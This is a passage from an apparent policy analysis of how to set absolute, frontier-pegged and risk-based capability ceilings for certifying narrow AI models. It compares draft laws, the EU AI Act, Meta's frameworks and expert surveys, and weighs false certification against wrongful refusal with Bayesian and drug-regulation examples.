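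Both methods need changes when a candidate passes by scoring low. Judges for a nursing exam have met many borderline nurses, but judges for a narrow-model certificate would have to imagine the most capable model that still deserves to be called narrow, without any experience of one. They would also tend to judge difficulty by human standards. A model may design the experiment well but fail to plan the route, so estimates made with a graduate in mind could be wrong for every task in the table.

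The safe direction for adjusting the threshold is also reversed. An exam panel that overestimates the borderline candidate sets the pass mark too high and fails some competent people, whereas a certification panel that overestimates the borderline narrow model sets the ceiling too high and certifies general models. Exam boards that are unsure and want to protect the public raise the pass mark by a few marks, but a certifier would lower the ceiling.

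The two-in-three chance in the bookmark method is also too generous for a ceiling, because someone who can try again doesn't need a reliable model. If a model solves a task once in ten attempts, ten independent attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success, which is almost the exam standard. The S-shaped curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted to their results shows how much this matters. If p is the chosen chance of success on a task at level l, the ability at the line is

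a = l + (1/k) · ln(p / (1 − p))

With k set at 1 and the bookmark on a task at level 4, requiring a two-in-three chance of success sets the threshold at an ability of 4.7, while requiring a one-in-ten chance sets it at 1.8. A certifier should use the lower threshold wherever users can retry and can recognise a right answer, as they can in most programming tasks.

### Working back from tolerable harm

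Thresholds anchored to the performance of guessers, older models or graduates have no fixed relation to danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes risk thresholds, which limit how likely a given harm may be, as distinct from capability thresholds, which limit what a model can do. For example, American aviation guidance sets a maximum probability of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent a safe landing. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

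Koessler and colleagues propose that regulators or companies first decide how much risk they will accept. Analysts then build a risk model, which traces how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold. Analysts can also use the risk model to identify safeguards that would bring the risk back down.

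A simplified calculation for the virus-design model shows the steps. Suppose N groups try to make a biological weapon each year, and a group that has a working design goes on to produce and release it with probability q. With ordinary tools, a group reaches a working design with probability p₀, and with the model's help this rises to p₁. The model then adds this many attacks a year:

R = N · q · (p₁ − p₀)

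Suppose the authority accepts at most 0.001 extra attacks a year, or one every thousand years. If N is 2 and q is 1%, the model may raise the chance of a working design by up to 5 percentage points, for example from 10% to 15%. To turn that into a ceiling on test scores, the authority could have volunteers attempt a harmless task of similar difficulty, with and without help from models with a range of scores, and find the score at which the volunteers' success rate rises by 5 points.

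All these inputs are invented, and real ones would be hard to get. If q is 5% instead of 1%, the permitted increase shrinks from 5 points to 1, and nobody has the data to tell those two values apart. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, contrasts AI with aviation, where regulators rely on long records and well-understood kinds of failure. It describes capability thresholds as a compromise, because capabilities are easier for developers to measure than risk and more directly related to harm than training computation is.

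Even the starting point for an absolute threshold requires a political decision. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition sets the severity of the harm but not an acceptable probability, and a risk threshold needs both. Whoever sets that probability must weigh harms against benefits and decide how much to spend on safeguards and how to treat uncertainty.

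Koessler and colleagues still think setting a limit on tolerable risk is worthwhile. An organisation that has written one down finds it harder to decide that the danger is acceptable once it has seen a promising model. It can also compare very different hazards on one scale. But Koessler and colleagues warn that a limit on estimated risk gives organisations a reason to produce low estimates, and they advise against making it the sole basis of a strict decision rule while the estimates are so unreliable. They want the limit to inform capability thresholds without determining them.

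A certificate needs a strict rule, so the risk model can help analysts choose the ceiling but can't replace it. The model is much better suited to hazard ceilings than to generality ceilings. Analysts can list the steps between a virus design and an attack, but they have no comparable list for the steps between a 30% score in general reasoning and a loss of human control, and no history from which to estimate the probabilities.

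### What experts think a threshold should rest on

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey on these choices, found more agreement about what makes a good threshold than about how to set one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the results in August 2025. Of the 379 experts invited in autumn 2024, 166 took part. Most of the invitations went to the expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich democracies, and the rest to other AI researchers. Respondents rated 98 statements, grouped under 13 questions, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The questions covered what qualities thresholds should have, who should set and check them, and what should happen when a model exceeds one. An open consultation drew another 45 participants.

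Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56). They also agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that governments should be able to enforce them (1.46). They opposed letting AI companies alone set thresholds (−1.43) and, less firmly, letting governments alone do so (−0.42), and preferred panels that include outside groups (1.08). They wanted different thresholds for different capabilities (1.06), which supports setting a ceiling for each capability rather than one for the total.

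Support for numbers was surprisingly weak. The statement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as ranges, averaged 0.62, and 32% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. Their views on how to justify a threshold were lukewarm too, apart from one:

| Proposed basis | Type of threshold | Mean agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Threat models (how a capability could lead to harm) | Capability | 1.05 |
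| Expert opinion | Risk | 0.63 |
| Studies of how much a model helps people | Capability | 0.61 |
| Limits used in other industries | Risk | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | Risk | 0.59 |
| Tolerable risk | Capability | 0.54 |
| Scaling laws | Training computation | 0.31 |
| Risks people accept in daily life | Risk | −0.02 |

The experts supported tracing how a model's abilities could lead to harm, but were less keen on deriving the threshold from a stated level of tolerable risk. Respondents from private companies slightly opposed doing so (−0.08), while the others favoured it (0.70). The average response was exactly zero on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a model. Respondents disagreed most about whether to define any thresholds by training computation, but they agreed that computation alone should not decide whether a model is unacceptably risky (1.20).

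Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and they acknowledge that the questionnaire may have implied that they are. The survey also concerned highly capable general models, not the certification of narrow ones. Respondents wanted thresholds that outsiders can check, but they also wanted them updated often, which is what the survey meant by "future-proof" (1.47), one of the most popular qualities.

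### Lines in draft laws and campaign proposals

Few proposals specify an absolute capability threshold. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a draft American law, announced in *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The draft, which the blogger thezvi reviews clause by clause in *RTFB*, sorts AI systems into tiers of concern. A system trained with less than 10^24 FLOP starts in the low tier and faces no restrictions. Above that, it is of medium concern, and the developer must register its plans and test the system every month. If the system scores 80% on any listed benchmark, the developer must stop training and report it. The system is then of high concern, and the developer needs separate permits for the hardware, the training, the possession of the trained model and its release.

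The draft does name a score, but it applies the same 80% to every benchmark on its list, and 80% is much harder to reach on some tests than on others. OpenAI had reported 86.4% for GPT-4 on MMLU a year before the draft appeared. More than a year after it appeared, the best model scored only about 5% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. An authority that wants one level of ability across several tests needs a different percentage for each.

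The draft offers a fast track, with a form of less than two pages, for narrow systems such as self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. thezvi objects that the decision should depend mainly on what a system can do, not what people use it for, and gives the example of a developer who adapts a general model into a recommendation engine. Jules Robins, another reader of the draft, pointed out that a developer could train a powerful model for a narrow purpose and end up with broad abilities. Predicting supply and demand really well, for instance, might require forecasting much of what happens in the world. MIRI's carve-outs have the same weakness. The draft does make it a misdemeanour to sabotage a benchmark result to avoid scrutiny, punishable by six months to a year in prison, which thezvi considers too light.

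The group's second draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, replaced the fast track with an exemption. It would exempt any developer who spends less than $1 billion on training or creates "narrow AI with limited applications" (Center for AI Policy, 2025). Developers of the largest general systems would need approval from independent auditors before release. The announcement gives no benchmark score or test of narrowness. Developers of narrow systems would no longer have to submit a form that an official could question, as the first draft required. They would decide for themselves whether the exemption applied, and the authority might never hear of the model.

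A spending limit also weakens quickly. At the rate of algorithmic progress that MIRI cites, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $110 million in two years, even if chips got no cheaper.

Both versions of PauseAI's proposal include a capability threshold. The first counts a general system as more powerful than GPT-4 if it has more than 10^12 parameters, takes more than 10^25 FLOP to train, or has abilities "expected to exceed GPT-4". PauseAI's *mitigating pause failures* explains that limits on size are not enough because better data and algorithms can make smaller models dangerous. The later version (PauseAI, 2025), dated 4 February 2025, survives on an unofficial mirror site. It replaces GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, which is GPT-4's reported score rounded down.

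DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, shows why the third condition matters. It has 671 billion parameters and used less than half the permitted FLOP, so it falls below both size limits, but DeepSeek reported an MMLU score of 90.8%, which puts it over the capability line. A public model had therefore crossed that line before the date on the proposal. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than DeepSeek-R1, but MMLU scores are too close to the maximum to show by how much.

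| Proposal | Size or cost limit | Capability line | Narrow systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy, 2024 draft | 10^24 FLOP | 80% on any listed benchmark | Two-page fast track |
| Center for AI Policy, 2025 draft | $1 billion spent on training | None in the announcement | Exempt |
| PauseAI, October 2024 | 10^12 parameters or 10^25 FLOP | Expected to exceed GPT-4 | Not targeted |
| PauseAI, February 2025 | 10^12 parameters or 10^25 FLOP | Expected to exceed 86% on MMLU | Not targeted |

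Both versions of the PauseAI proposal state that they do not target narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. But the later version defines a general model as any model that meets one of three conditions. A weather model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP would meet this definition, even though the next sentence of the proposal would class it as narrow. The proposal does not explain which classification should apply.

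None of these texts has become law, and nobody has yet had to defend an absolute capability threshold in court. Stricter proposals also seem less likely to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's study of events up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding American state bills failed, while modest ones that follow existing company practice have passed.

### How a fixed score loses its meaning

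FrontierMath shows how quickly a difficult test can become too easy. When Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, launched the test's hardest tier with 50 problems in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. Fourteen months later, in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected edition, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that it could no longer distinguish the best models from one another. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported both scores in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

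If an authority had set a generality ceiling of 30% on this tier at its launch, every model would have passed, including the most capable general assistants. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra would have exceeded the same ceiling, but a good general assistant that was weak at advanced mathematics might still have passed. A test this hard is a poor tool for certifying narrowness, because ordinary general models can also score low.

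Saturation matters less when the threshold is a low ceiling on an easier test. If the authority refuses models that score above 50% on MMLU, the best models, which now exceed 90%, fail anyway, and a score of 50% still represents about the same ability. Leaked questions are a greater danger, because training on them raises scores without any gain in ability. This mostly causes wrongful refusals, since a narrow language model may have memorised answers to questions it could not work out.

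Faulty questions, by contrast, make a model look less capable than it is. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the second edition of FrontierMath, published in June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of all problems. Not every error changes a score, but if the answer key is wrong for a fifth of the questions, a model that can solve half the questions will score only about 40%. Exam boards tend to find out about wrong answer keys because candidates complain, but an applicant for a narrow-model certificate benefits from a lower score and so has a reason not to report the error.

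Correcting a test creates another problem for a rule that names it. The new edition has 43 problems in the hardest tier instead of 50. A model that solved 15 of the original 50 scored exactly 30%. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, its score is now 34.9%, and it goes from passing to failing without having changed. A legal threshold of "30% on FrontierMath Tier 4" does not specify which result counts.

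### When an absolute line is worth having

The main advantage of an absolute threshold is that developers know where it is. A company can test its earlier models, estimate how close the next one will come and decide whether to fund it. Inspectors from different countries can repeat the test and should get the same result, which matters in an agreement between governments that don't trust each other. A threshold based on harm is also easier to justify to an applicant, because a model that helps someone make a virus more dangerous is no safer if a competitor's model does it better.

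Most of the faults come from treating a score on a particular test as the ability itself. Drafters can avoid this by writing the ability into the rule and putting the test and its passing score in a technical annex, which the authority replaces when the test is no longer useful. The rule would be a little less predictable, since applicants would have to trust the authority to keep the threshold at the same level of ability. A preserved reference model makes this easier to check, because anyone with a copy can run it on the new test.

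A risk model is the best anchor for hazard ceilings, despite its rough inputs, because it is the only one that starts from harm. Even a poor estimate makes the authority state what harm it fears and how the AI model would contribute to it, so critics can challenge each assumption separately. For generality ceilings, a reference model looks more workable than a human standard. It would be tested in each domain with the same tools as the applicant's model, and a panel of judges could check whether the resulting threshold is sensible.

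If the ceiling stays at what a 2023 assistant could do, it will exclude more and more useful specialised language models. Developers often build these by adapting a general model, and even the cheap general models keep improving, so a specialist can exceed the ceiling simply because of the model underneath. The authority would be right to refuse such specialists if an assistant of that strength is dangerous in itself, but not if it chose the 2023 model only because that model was familiar.

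## Thresholds pegged to the most capable models

A threshold pegged to the most capable models does not become outdated in this way, because it rises whenever a better general model appears. The authority has to decide how far a narrow model must stay behind those models outside its field, instead of setting an absolute limit on its capability there.

### Four forms of peg

An authority can set the threshold a fixed distance below the best model's score (such as 25 points), at a share of that score (such as a quarter) or at the best score from two years ago. It can also base the threshold on added risk, meaning the harm a model makes possible beyond what existing tools and AI models already allow. The first three methods compare test scores, so they suit generality ceilings, while added risk suits hazard ceilings.

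A threshold pegged to the most capable models rises as those models improve. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 150 in August 2025, for OpenAI's GPT-5, to 167 in September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A ceiling set 25 points below the best score would have risen from 125 to 142. An authority using that ceiling would have refused to certify a model scoring 129 in August 2025 and then certified the same model, unchanged, thirteen months later.

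Under a peg like this, a model that is refused certification can pass later, unchanged, once the ceiling has risen enough. If the frontier rose steadily between those dates, the ceiling rose about 1.3 points a month, and the company had to wait about three months. A company that can wait has little reason to remove general abilities from its model.

Other pegs would have given different ceilings. Five-sixths of the best score was also 125 in August 2025, but in September 2026, when the best score was 167, it was 139, compared with 142 under the 25-point rule. The index has no natural zero, so a percentage of a score is no more meaningful than a percentage of a Celsius temperature. A time lag is easier to interpret. GPT-4, the leader in March 2023, scores about 126, and OpenAI's o1, the leader in December 2024, scores about 142. The 25-point gap therefore represented about 29 months of progress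 in August 2025 and about 21 months in September 2026. When progress speeds up, a fixed point gap lets certified models follow the frontier more closely in time, while a fixed time lag widens the gap in ability.

Setting the ceiling as a share of the best model's score makes more sense on a test marked from 0 to 100%, until the test saturates. Once the best model scores close to 100%, a ceiling at a quarter of its score stays near 25% however much the best models improve. The ceiling has then become an absolute threshold, though no one decided that it should. The authority can make it track the best models again by running the best model on a harder test, as it would with a preserved reference model.

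The authority must also decide which models count as the frontier. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, lists seven as of May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek. Sexton adds that OpenAI and Anthropic were limiting access to their latest models to selected organisations because the models were so effective at cyber attack and defence. If such a model counts, the ceiling rises because of an ability that most people cannot use. If a company keeps its best model secret, the authority will set the ceiling lower than it intended, which at least reduces false certification.

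### The European definition of high-impact capabilities

The EU's AI Act sets a threshold relative to the most capable models, but uses it to impose duties rather than grant exemptions. A general-purpose model counts as a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Recital 111 justifies this on the grounds that systemic risks result from "particularly high capabilities". The definition therefore compares a model with others, even though the justification concerns how capable it is in absolute terms.

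Since companies cannot easily apply such a definition, Article 51 adds a number. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and it requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art". The Act therefore uses an absolute number as a proxy for a pegged definition, and the Commission has to keep the number consistent with the definition.

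Many models above a fixed compute threshold are soon no longer among the most capable. Kumar and Manning (2025) report in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP by April 2025. Sexton's list of frontier models from a year later has seven entries. The provider of an older or weaker model can try to rebut the presumption, but Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, notes that the provider must supply the evidence and that the criteria are qualitative. The Commission has wide discretion to decide whether a model matches "the most advanced models".

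One way to make the definition measurable comes from Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*. This is the Joint Research Centre study that derives its weights from principal components analysis, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Its worked example uses four tests, covering broad knowledge (K, measured by MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (G, by GPQA-diamond), competition mathematics (M, by MATH-level-5) and short programming tasks (P, by HumanEval). With each result written as a share between 0 and 1, the combined score is

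2.60K + 3.27G + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

The regulator picks a model it considers borderline and uses that model's score as the threshold. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as an example, which puts the threshold at 0.99. A model that scored 60% on each test would get 0.84, just below the threshold.

Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend updating the threshold every six months so that it separates the weakest of the "most advanced" models from the strongest model outside that group. An unchanged model can therefore lose its high-impact status when the threshold rises. They leave open how many models belong in the most advanced group, and the formula doesn't determine this. If the regulator adds a weaker model to the group, the threshold drops to include it. A certifier who set a ceiling for narrow models in the same way would lower it, making certification stricter, by counting more models as frontier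 models.

### Counting the models near the largest training run

Pegging the threshold to training compute is simpler. Kumar and Manning compare a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP with one that captures every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. They forecast how many models each would capture up to 2028.

They start with the total computation available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. This rate is a weighted average of one forecast (3.4-fold) and the growth in training computation from 2017 to 2023 (6.3-fold). For 2025 and 2026, they assign 40% of the total to training models that are released, and for the next two years, 30%. They then divide this training share among models of different sizes as developers did from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90% of training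 computation. The largest model's share varies from year to year, so they draw it mostly from a range of 5% to 50%. They run the forecast 1,000 times and report the median and the range of the middle 90% of results.

By the end of 2028, the fixed line captures between 103 and 306 models, while the pegged line captures a median of 14 to 16 new ones each year. These figures can't be compared directly, because one is a running total and the other an annual count. Subtracting each median total from the next gives a rough annual figure for the fixed line:

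| Year | Fixed line, total so far (90% range) | Fixed line, new that year (from medians) | Pegged line, new that year (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 22 | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 32 | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 40 | 16 (7–31) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 48 | 15 (7–35) |

A regulator can plan its staff and laboratories if it must review about 15 models every year, but if the number grows from 22 this year to 48 three years later, it will either fall behind or check each model less thoroughly.

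But the steady count depends heavily on Kumar and Manning's assumption that developers will keep dividing computation among models as they have in the past. If all training runs grow fourfold, for example, the same number stay within a factor of ten of the largest. The actual counts were less steady, at 7, 19, 16 and 11 from 2020 to 2023. All four fall within the method's ranges for those years, but the ranges are wide. The dataset also covers only notable models, such as those that are highly cited or expensive to train, so it misses many smaller ones.

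A separate forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), puts the number of notable models within a factor of ten of the largest training run in 2030 at 11 in its median scenario, 3 in its conservative one and 56 in its aggressive one. Epoch chose these numbers as inputs, based on past trends and its staff's judgement, so they are not independent evidence that the count will stay flat. Their wide range shows how much the count depends on whether a few companies or many can afford the largest runs.

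Even a steady count of models above the pegged threshold would not measure danger. By the medians in the table, about 33 of the 48 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would fall below that threshold. Each would have used more training computation than the EU now treats as a sign of systemic risk, and would escape review only because other models had used even more. Kumar and Manning say the choice between the two thresholds depends partly on whether risk comes from computation in absolute terms or relative to the frontier.

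The steady count is also less useful to a certifier than to a regulator of frontier models, because it covers models that are close to the most capable and would not qualify as narrow. A certifier's workload depends on how many developers apply, and most applications will probably be for less capable models.

A threshold pegged to computation can also miss capable models. Meta said in April 2026 that its new model, Muse Spark, achieved the same capabilities as its earlier Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute", as Fortune (2026) reported. If the company's own claim is right, a threshold set at a tenth of the larger model's compute would miss an equally capable model. For a similar reason, Sexton prefers a moving definition based on capability, for which computation is only a workable proxy.

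An authority that wants a ceiling to keep pace with the frontier can still limit how far it rises. If F is the best model's score, d the chosen distance and A a fixed maximum based on danger, the rule would be

ceiling = the lower of F − d and A

With d at 25 and A at 130, the ceiling on Epoch's index would have been 125 in August 2025 and 130, instead of 142, in September 2026. This works only if the authority can justify A, which is an absolute threshold, so adding a peg does not remove the need to set one.

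### Added risk and Meta's "uniquely enable" test

Pegging a threshold to added risk assumes that withholding a model prevents little if people can do the same harm without it. Meta built this idea into its developer safety framework, a published policy that ties safeguards to capability thresholds. Version 1.1 of the *Frontier AI Framework* (Meta, 2025) assigned a model to the critical tier if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario, such as a small group mastering the laboratory work for a biological weapon, and no safeguard could prevent it. Meta would then stop development. An appendix defined "uniquely enable" to mean that the scenario would not occur without this particular model.

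On a literal reading, a competitor's release could change the result. If two companies had equally dangerous models and one released first, the other's model would no longer be essential to the harm. Meta also considered only "net new" outcomes, which nobody could bring about with existing tools and resources. In the studies measuring how much a model helps people, the comparison group could use textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. Each dangerous release could therefore raise the baseline for the next one.

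The virus-design example shows how this adds up. There, a group using ordinary tools has a 10% chance of reaching a working design, and the authority lets a model raise that chance by up to 5 percentage points. Suppose three models arrive in turn, and the authority compares each with everything already available:

| Model | Chance of a working design | Increase over what was available | Increase over ordinary tools |
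|---|---|---|---|
| First | 14% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Second | 18% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Third | 22% | 4 points | 12 points |

All three pass, although together they raise the chance by 12 percentage points. With two groups trying each year and a 1% chance that a working design leads to a release, that means 0.0024 extra attacks a year, more than twice the 0.001 the authority was willing to accept. If it had kept ordinary tools as the baseline, it would have refused the second and third models.

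Meta has since changed the baseline. Version 2, now called the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, came out on 8 April 2026, according to Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Under this version, a model reaches the high tier if its deployment could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whether or not other models could do the same. An outcome now counts as net new if people cannot achieve it with existing tools and "without access to general-purpose AI", so competitors' models no longer raise the baseline. Several of the cyber scenarios also compare cost and time with what would be feasible without frontier AI.

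The phrase "uniquely enable" remains in one part of the critical tier's definition. A model reaches that tier if continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if its deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Meta still tests comparable models as a reference class, but it uses them to anticipate risks and put results in context. The same approach makes sense for a certifier, which can use tests of other companies' models to judge whether a result is plausible without letting those models raise the hazard ceiling.

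### What a halt changes

A halt removes much of the difference between pegged and absolute ceilings, because a pegged ceiling stays the same if nobody trains better general models. The drafters must still decide whether to fix the ceiling at its level on the day the halt begins or let it keep tracking the most capable models.

A frozen peg is in effect an absolute threshold. If a halt had begun in September 2026, a 25-point peg would have set the ceiling at 142, and drafters could have written that number into the rules instead. California's legislators tried a version of a frozen peg in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor later vetoed. The version the state Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much computation "in 2024". *Legal Considerations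 for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the second condition as an attempt to keep up with algorithms that achieve more with less computation.

The first model above 10^26 operations in Epoch AI's dataset is xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, so the draft had no existing model to use as a reference. Officials would have had to estimate how well a model that nobody had built in 2024 would have performed. The drafters later replaced this condition with a minimum training cost of $100 million. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* adds that if a law of this kind did not clearly authorise an agency to turn its wording into a number each year, companies could challenge the number in an American court. A frozen peg should therefore name existing models that the authority can keep and test.

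A threshold pegged to the best current models can keep rising during a halt. MIRI's draft agreement allows further training of older models, up to 10^23 FLOP, so the best of them may improve legally. Exemptions could also raise the threshold. Suppose the authority sets each domain's ceiling by the best score in that domain, then exempts a tool whose declared field is coding. If the tool sets a new top score in coding, the coding ceiling rises for every chemistry assistant and translation model.

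Illicit training creates the worst incentive. If inspectors discovered a secret model that scored 180 on Epoch's index and counted it as the frontier, the threshold pegged 25 points below the frontier would rise from 142 to 155, so one developer's violation would relax the rule for everyone else. The authority could exclude illegal and exempted models and ignore later improvements to old ones, but the threshold would then be frozen.

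### When stronger models are already in legal use

The case for pegging is also strongest during a halt. The MIRI draft lets people keep using models created before the agreement, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Suppose GPT-6 Astra, which scores 167, is still in use when the halt begins, and a company applies to certify a translation model that scores 135. Under an absolute ceiling of 125, the authority would refuse. The refusal would deprive translators of a useful tool and seems to protect nobody, because anyone who wants general ability can already get far more of it from Astra.

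MIRI wants to keep new training below the frontier, mainly so that nobody trains superintelligence or another unacceptably dangerous AI. It hopes the dangerous level lies above the best existing models but does not know how far above, and nobody knows how much computation would reach it. It compares this to driving in fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right decision is to brake. It also thinks current models may be close to some dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research on their own.

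MIRI distinguishes this aim from trying to stop all AI progress. Someone worried about job losses might want to prevent any model better than those already in use, because even small improvements could matter. MIRI wants the margin below the frontier as a precaution against uncertainty.

These reasons concern limits on computation, which officials must apply before they know what a training run will produce. They are weaker once the model exists. If the translation model scores 135 after thorough testing, the authority knows much more about it than it could have learned from the FLOP count, though the tests may still have missed something. The argument from older models therefore supports a higher ceiling at the final test, but it doesn't support making large training runs easier to approve.

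Pegging the threshold to the most capable models also assumes that the old and new models are equally easy to obtain and alter. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model later. If a new translation model is open-weight, anyone can copy it and train it further, and no one can recall the copies. People would gain something they did not have before, even if a stronger model was already available as a service. The comparison is fairer with old models that are also open-weight, such as DeepSeek-R1, because refusing to certify a weaker new model will not remove those from circulation.

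An authority could set its generality ceiling at or below the ability of the strongest open-weight general model on the day the halt begins, provided it judges that model safe enough to accept more like it. If that model is already dangerous, its availability is a poor reason to permit others, since every new copy or variant gives more people a chance to misuse it. The authority would also have to lower the ceiling if governments later restricted the older models, because the case for accepting similar new ones depends on the old ones remaining in use.

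## Weighing a false certificate against blocked scientific work

An authority that has chosen a ceiling will still certify some general models and refuse some narrow ones. It has to decide how much worse one mistake is than the other. It can then work out how sure it must be that a model is narrow before certifying it.

### How sure the authority has to be

Let p be the probability that the applicant's model is general or dangerous, given its test results and everything else the authority knows. Let L_C be the loss from false certification and L_R the loss from wrongful refusal. If the authority certifies, its expected loss is p · L_C, and if it refuses, its expected loss is (1 − p) · L_R. Certifying is better when

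p · L_C < (1 − p) · L_R

which rearranges to

p < L_R / (L_C + L_R)

If a false certificate does 99 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the authority should certify only if the chance that the model is general is below 1%. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, it should certify whenever that chance is below 50%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so the authority doesn't need to estimate either one in dollars or lives.

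Under this rule, the test score affects the decision only by changing p. The size of that change depends on the quality of the test and on who applies for certification.

### A thousand applicants

Suppose 1,000 developers apply and 5% of their models are general. The test catches 90% of the general models and clears 95% of the narrow ones. A second group of 1,000 takes the same test, but 20% of its models are general:

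| | 5% general | 20% general |
|---|---|---|
| General models among applicants | 50 | 200 |
| False certificates | 5 | 20 |
| Narrow models certified | about 902 | 760 |
| Wrongful refusals | about 48 | 40 |
| Chance that a certified model is general | 0.55% | 2.6% |

If a false certificate counts as 99 units of loss and a wrongful refusal as one, the chance that a passing model is general must stay within 1%. The first group's 0.55% meets that limit, but the second group's 2.6% does not, so a pass justifies a certificate only in the first group, even though the test is equally accurate in both. In the second group, certifying every model that passes produces a loss of 2,020 units, while refusing every model produces a loss of only 800. The test would have to detect more than 96% of general models to bring the second group's chance below 1%. The original test is good enough only while fewer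 than about 9% of applicants are general.

These percentages are averages over all the models that passed. A model just under the ceiling is more likely to be general than one far below it, so an authority that looks only at the average can set the ceiling too high. Suppose that in the first group 3 of the 5 missed general models, and 100 of the narrow ones, scored just under the ceiling. The chance that a model in that band is general is 2.9%, compared with the average of 0.55%, so the authority should lower the ceiling to exclude the band. This adds 100 wrongful refusals but prevents three false certificates, which together count as 297 units.

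### Developers choose whether to apply

The share of general models among applicants also depends on the test, because a lenient test encourages developers to submit them. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) analyses the same problem mathematically for drug regulators. A company pays C for a clinical trial and earns R if the regulator approves the drug. If a useless drug has a probability τ of approval, a company that knows its drug is useless still profits on average when τ · R is more than C.

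Under Bates and colleagues' simplified version of the usual American rule, which requires two successful trials, a useless drug is approved 0.0625% of the time. If the trials cost $50 million, a company testing a useless drug would lose $49 million on average if approval were worth $1 billion, but gain $13 million if it were worth $100 billion. Bates and colleagues conclude that the regulator should set the chance of approving a useless drug, τ, well below C/R, where C is the cost of the trials and R is the value of approval. The standard should therefore be stricter where approval is worth more. If applicants as a group are not losing money, the share of bad approvals is at most τ · R / C.

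In the invented example, a general model passes the test 10% of the time. If applying costs $1 million and a certificate is worth $50 million, the developer of a general model expects to gain $4 million by applying. More such developers would apply, and the 5% could rise towards 20%. To remove the incentive, the authority could raise the cost of applying above $5 million or improve the test until it misses fewer than 2% of general models.

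A $5 million fee would also keep out university laboratories, whose models may be valuable to science but earn little. A deposit that the authority keeps if the model fails would put more of the burden on applicants with general models. With the $1 million fee unchanged, a deposit of $4.5 million would make it unprofitable to apply with a general model. A developer with a narrow model, which fails 5% of the time, would lose about $225,000 of the deposit on average.

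### Error rates in drug approval

Drug regulators also have to weigh the risk of approving a drug that does not work against the risk of rejecting one that does. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving an ineffective drug, whatever the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, instead derive the error rate from how much each mistake would harm patients. They find that the regulator should accept a rate of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, which had no effective treatment. For prostate cancer, they find that the best rate is 1.2% to 1.5%, which is stricter than the usual standard.

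The earlier working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo's *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015), sets out the method in detail. They measure losses on a scale from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. The cost of taking an ineffective drug is 0.07 per patient, based on American figures for the harm done by medical treatment. The cost of rejecting an effective drug is the severity of the disease:

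severity = (D + YLD) / (D + N)

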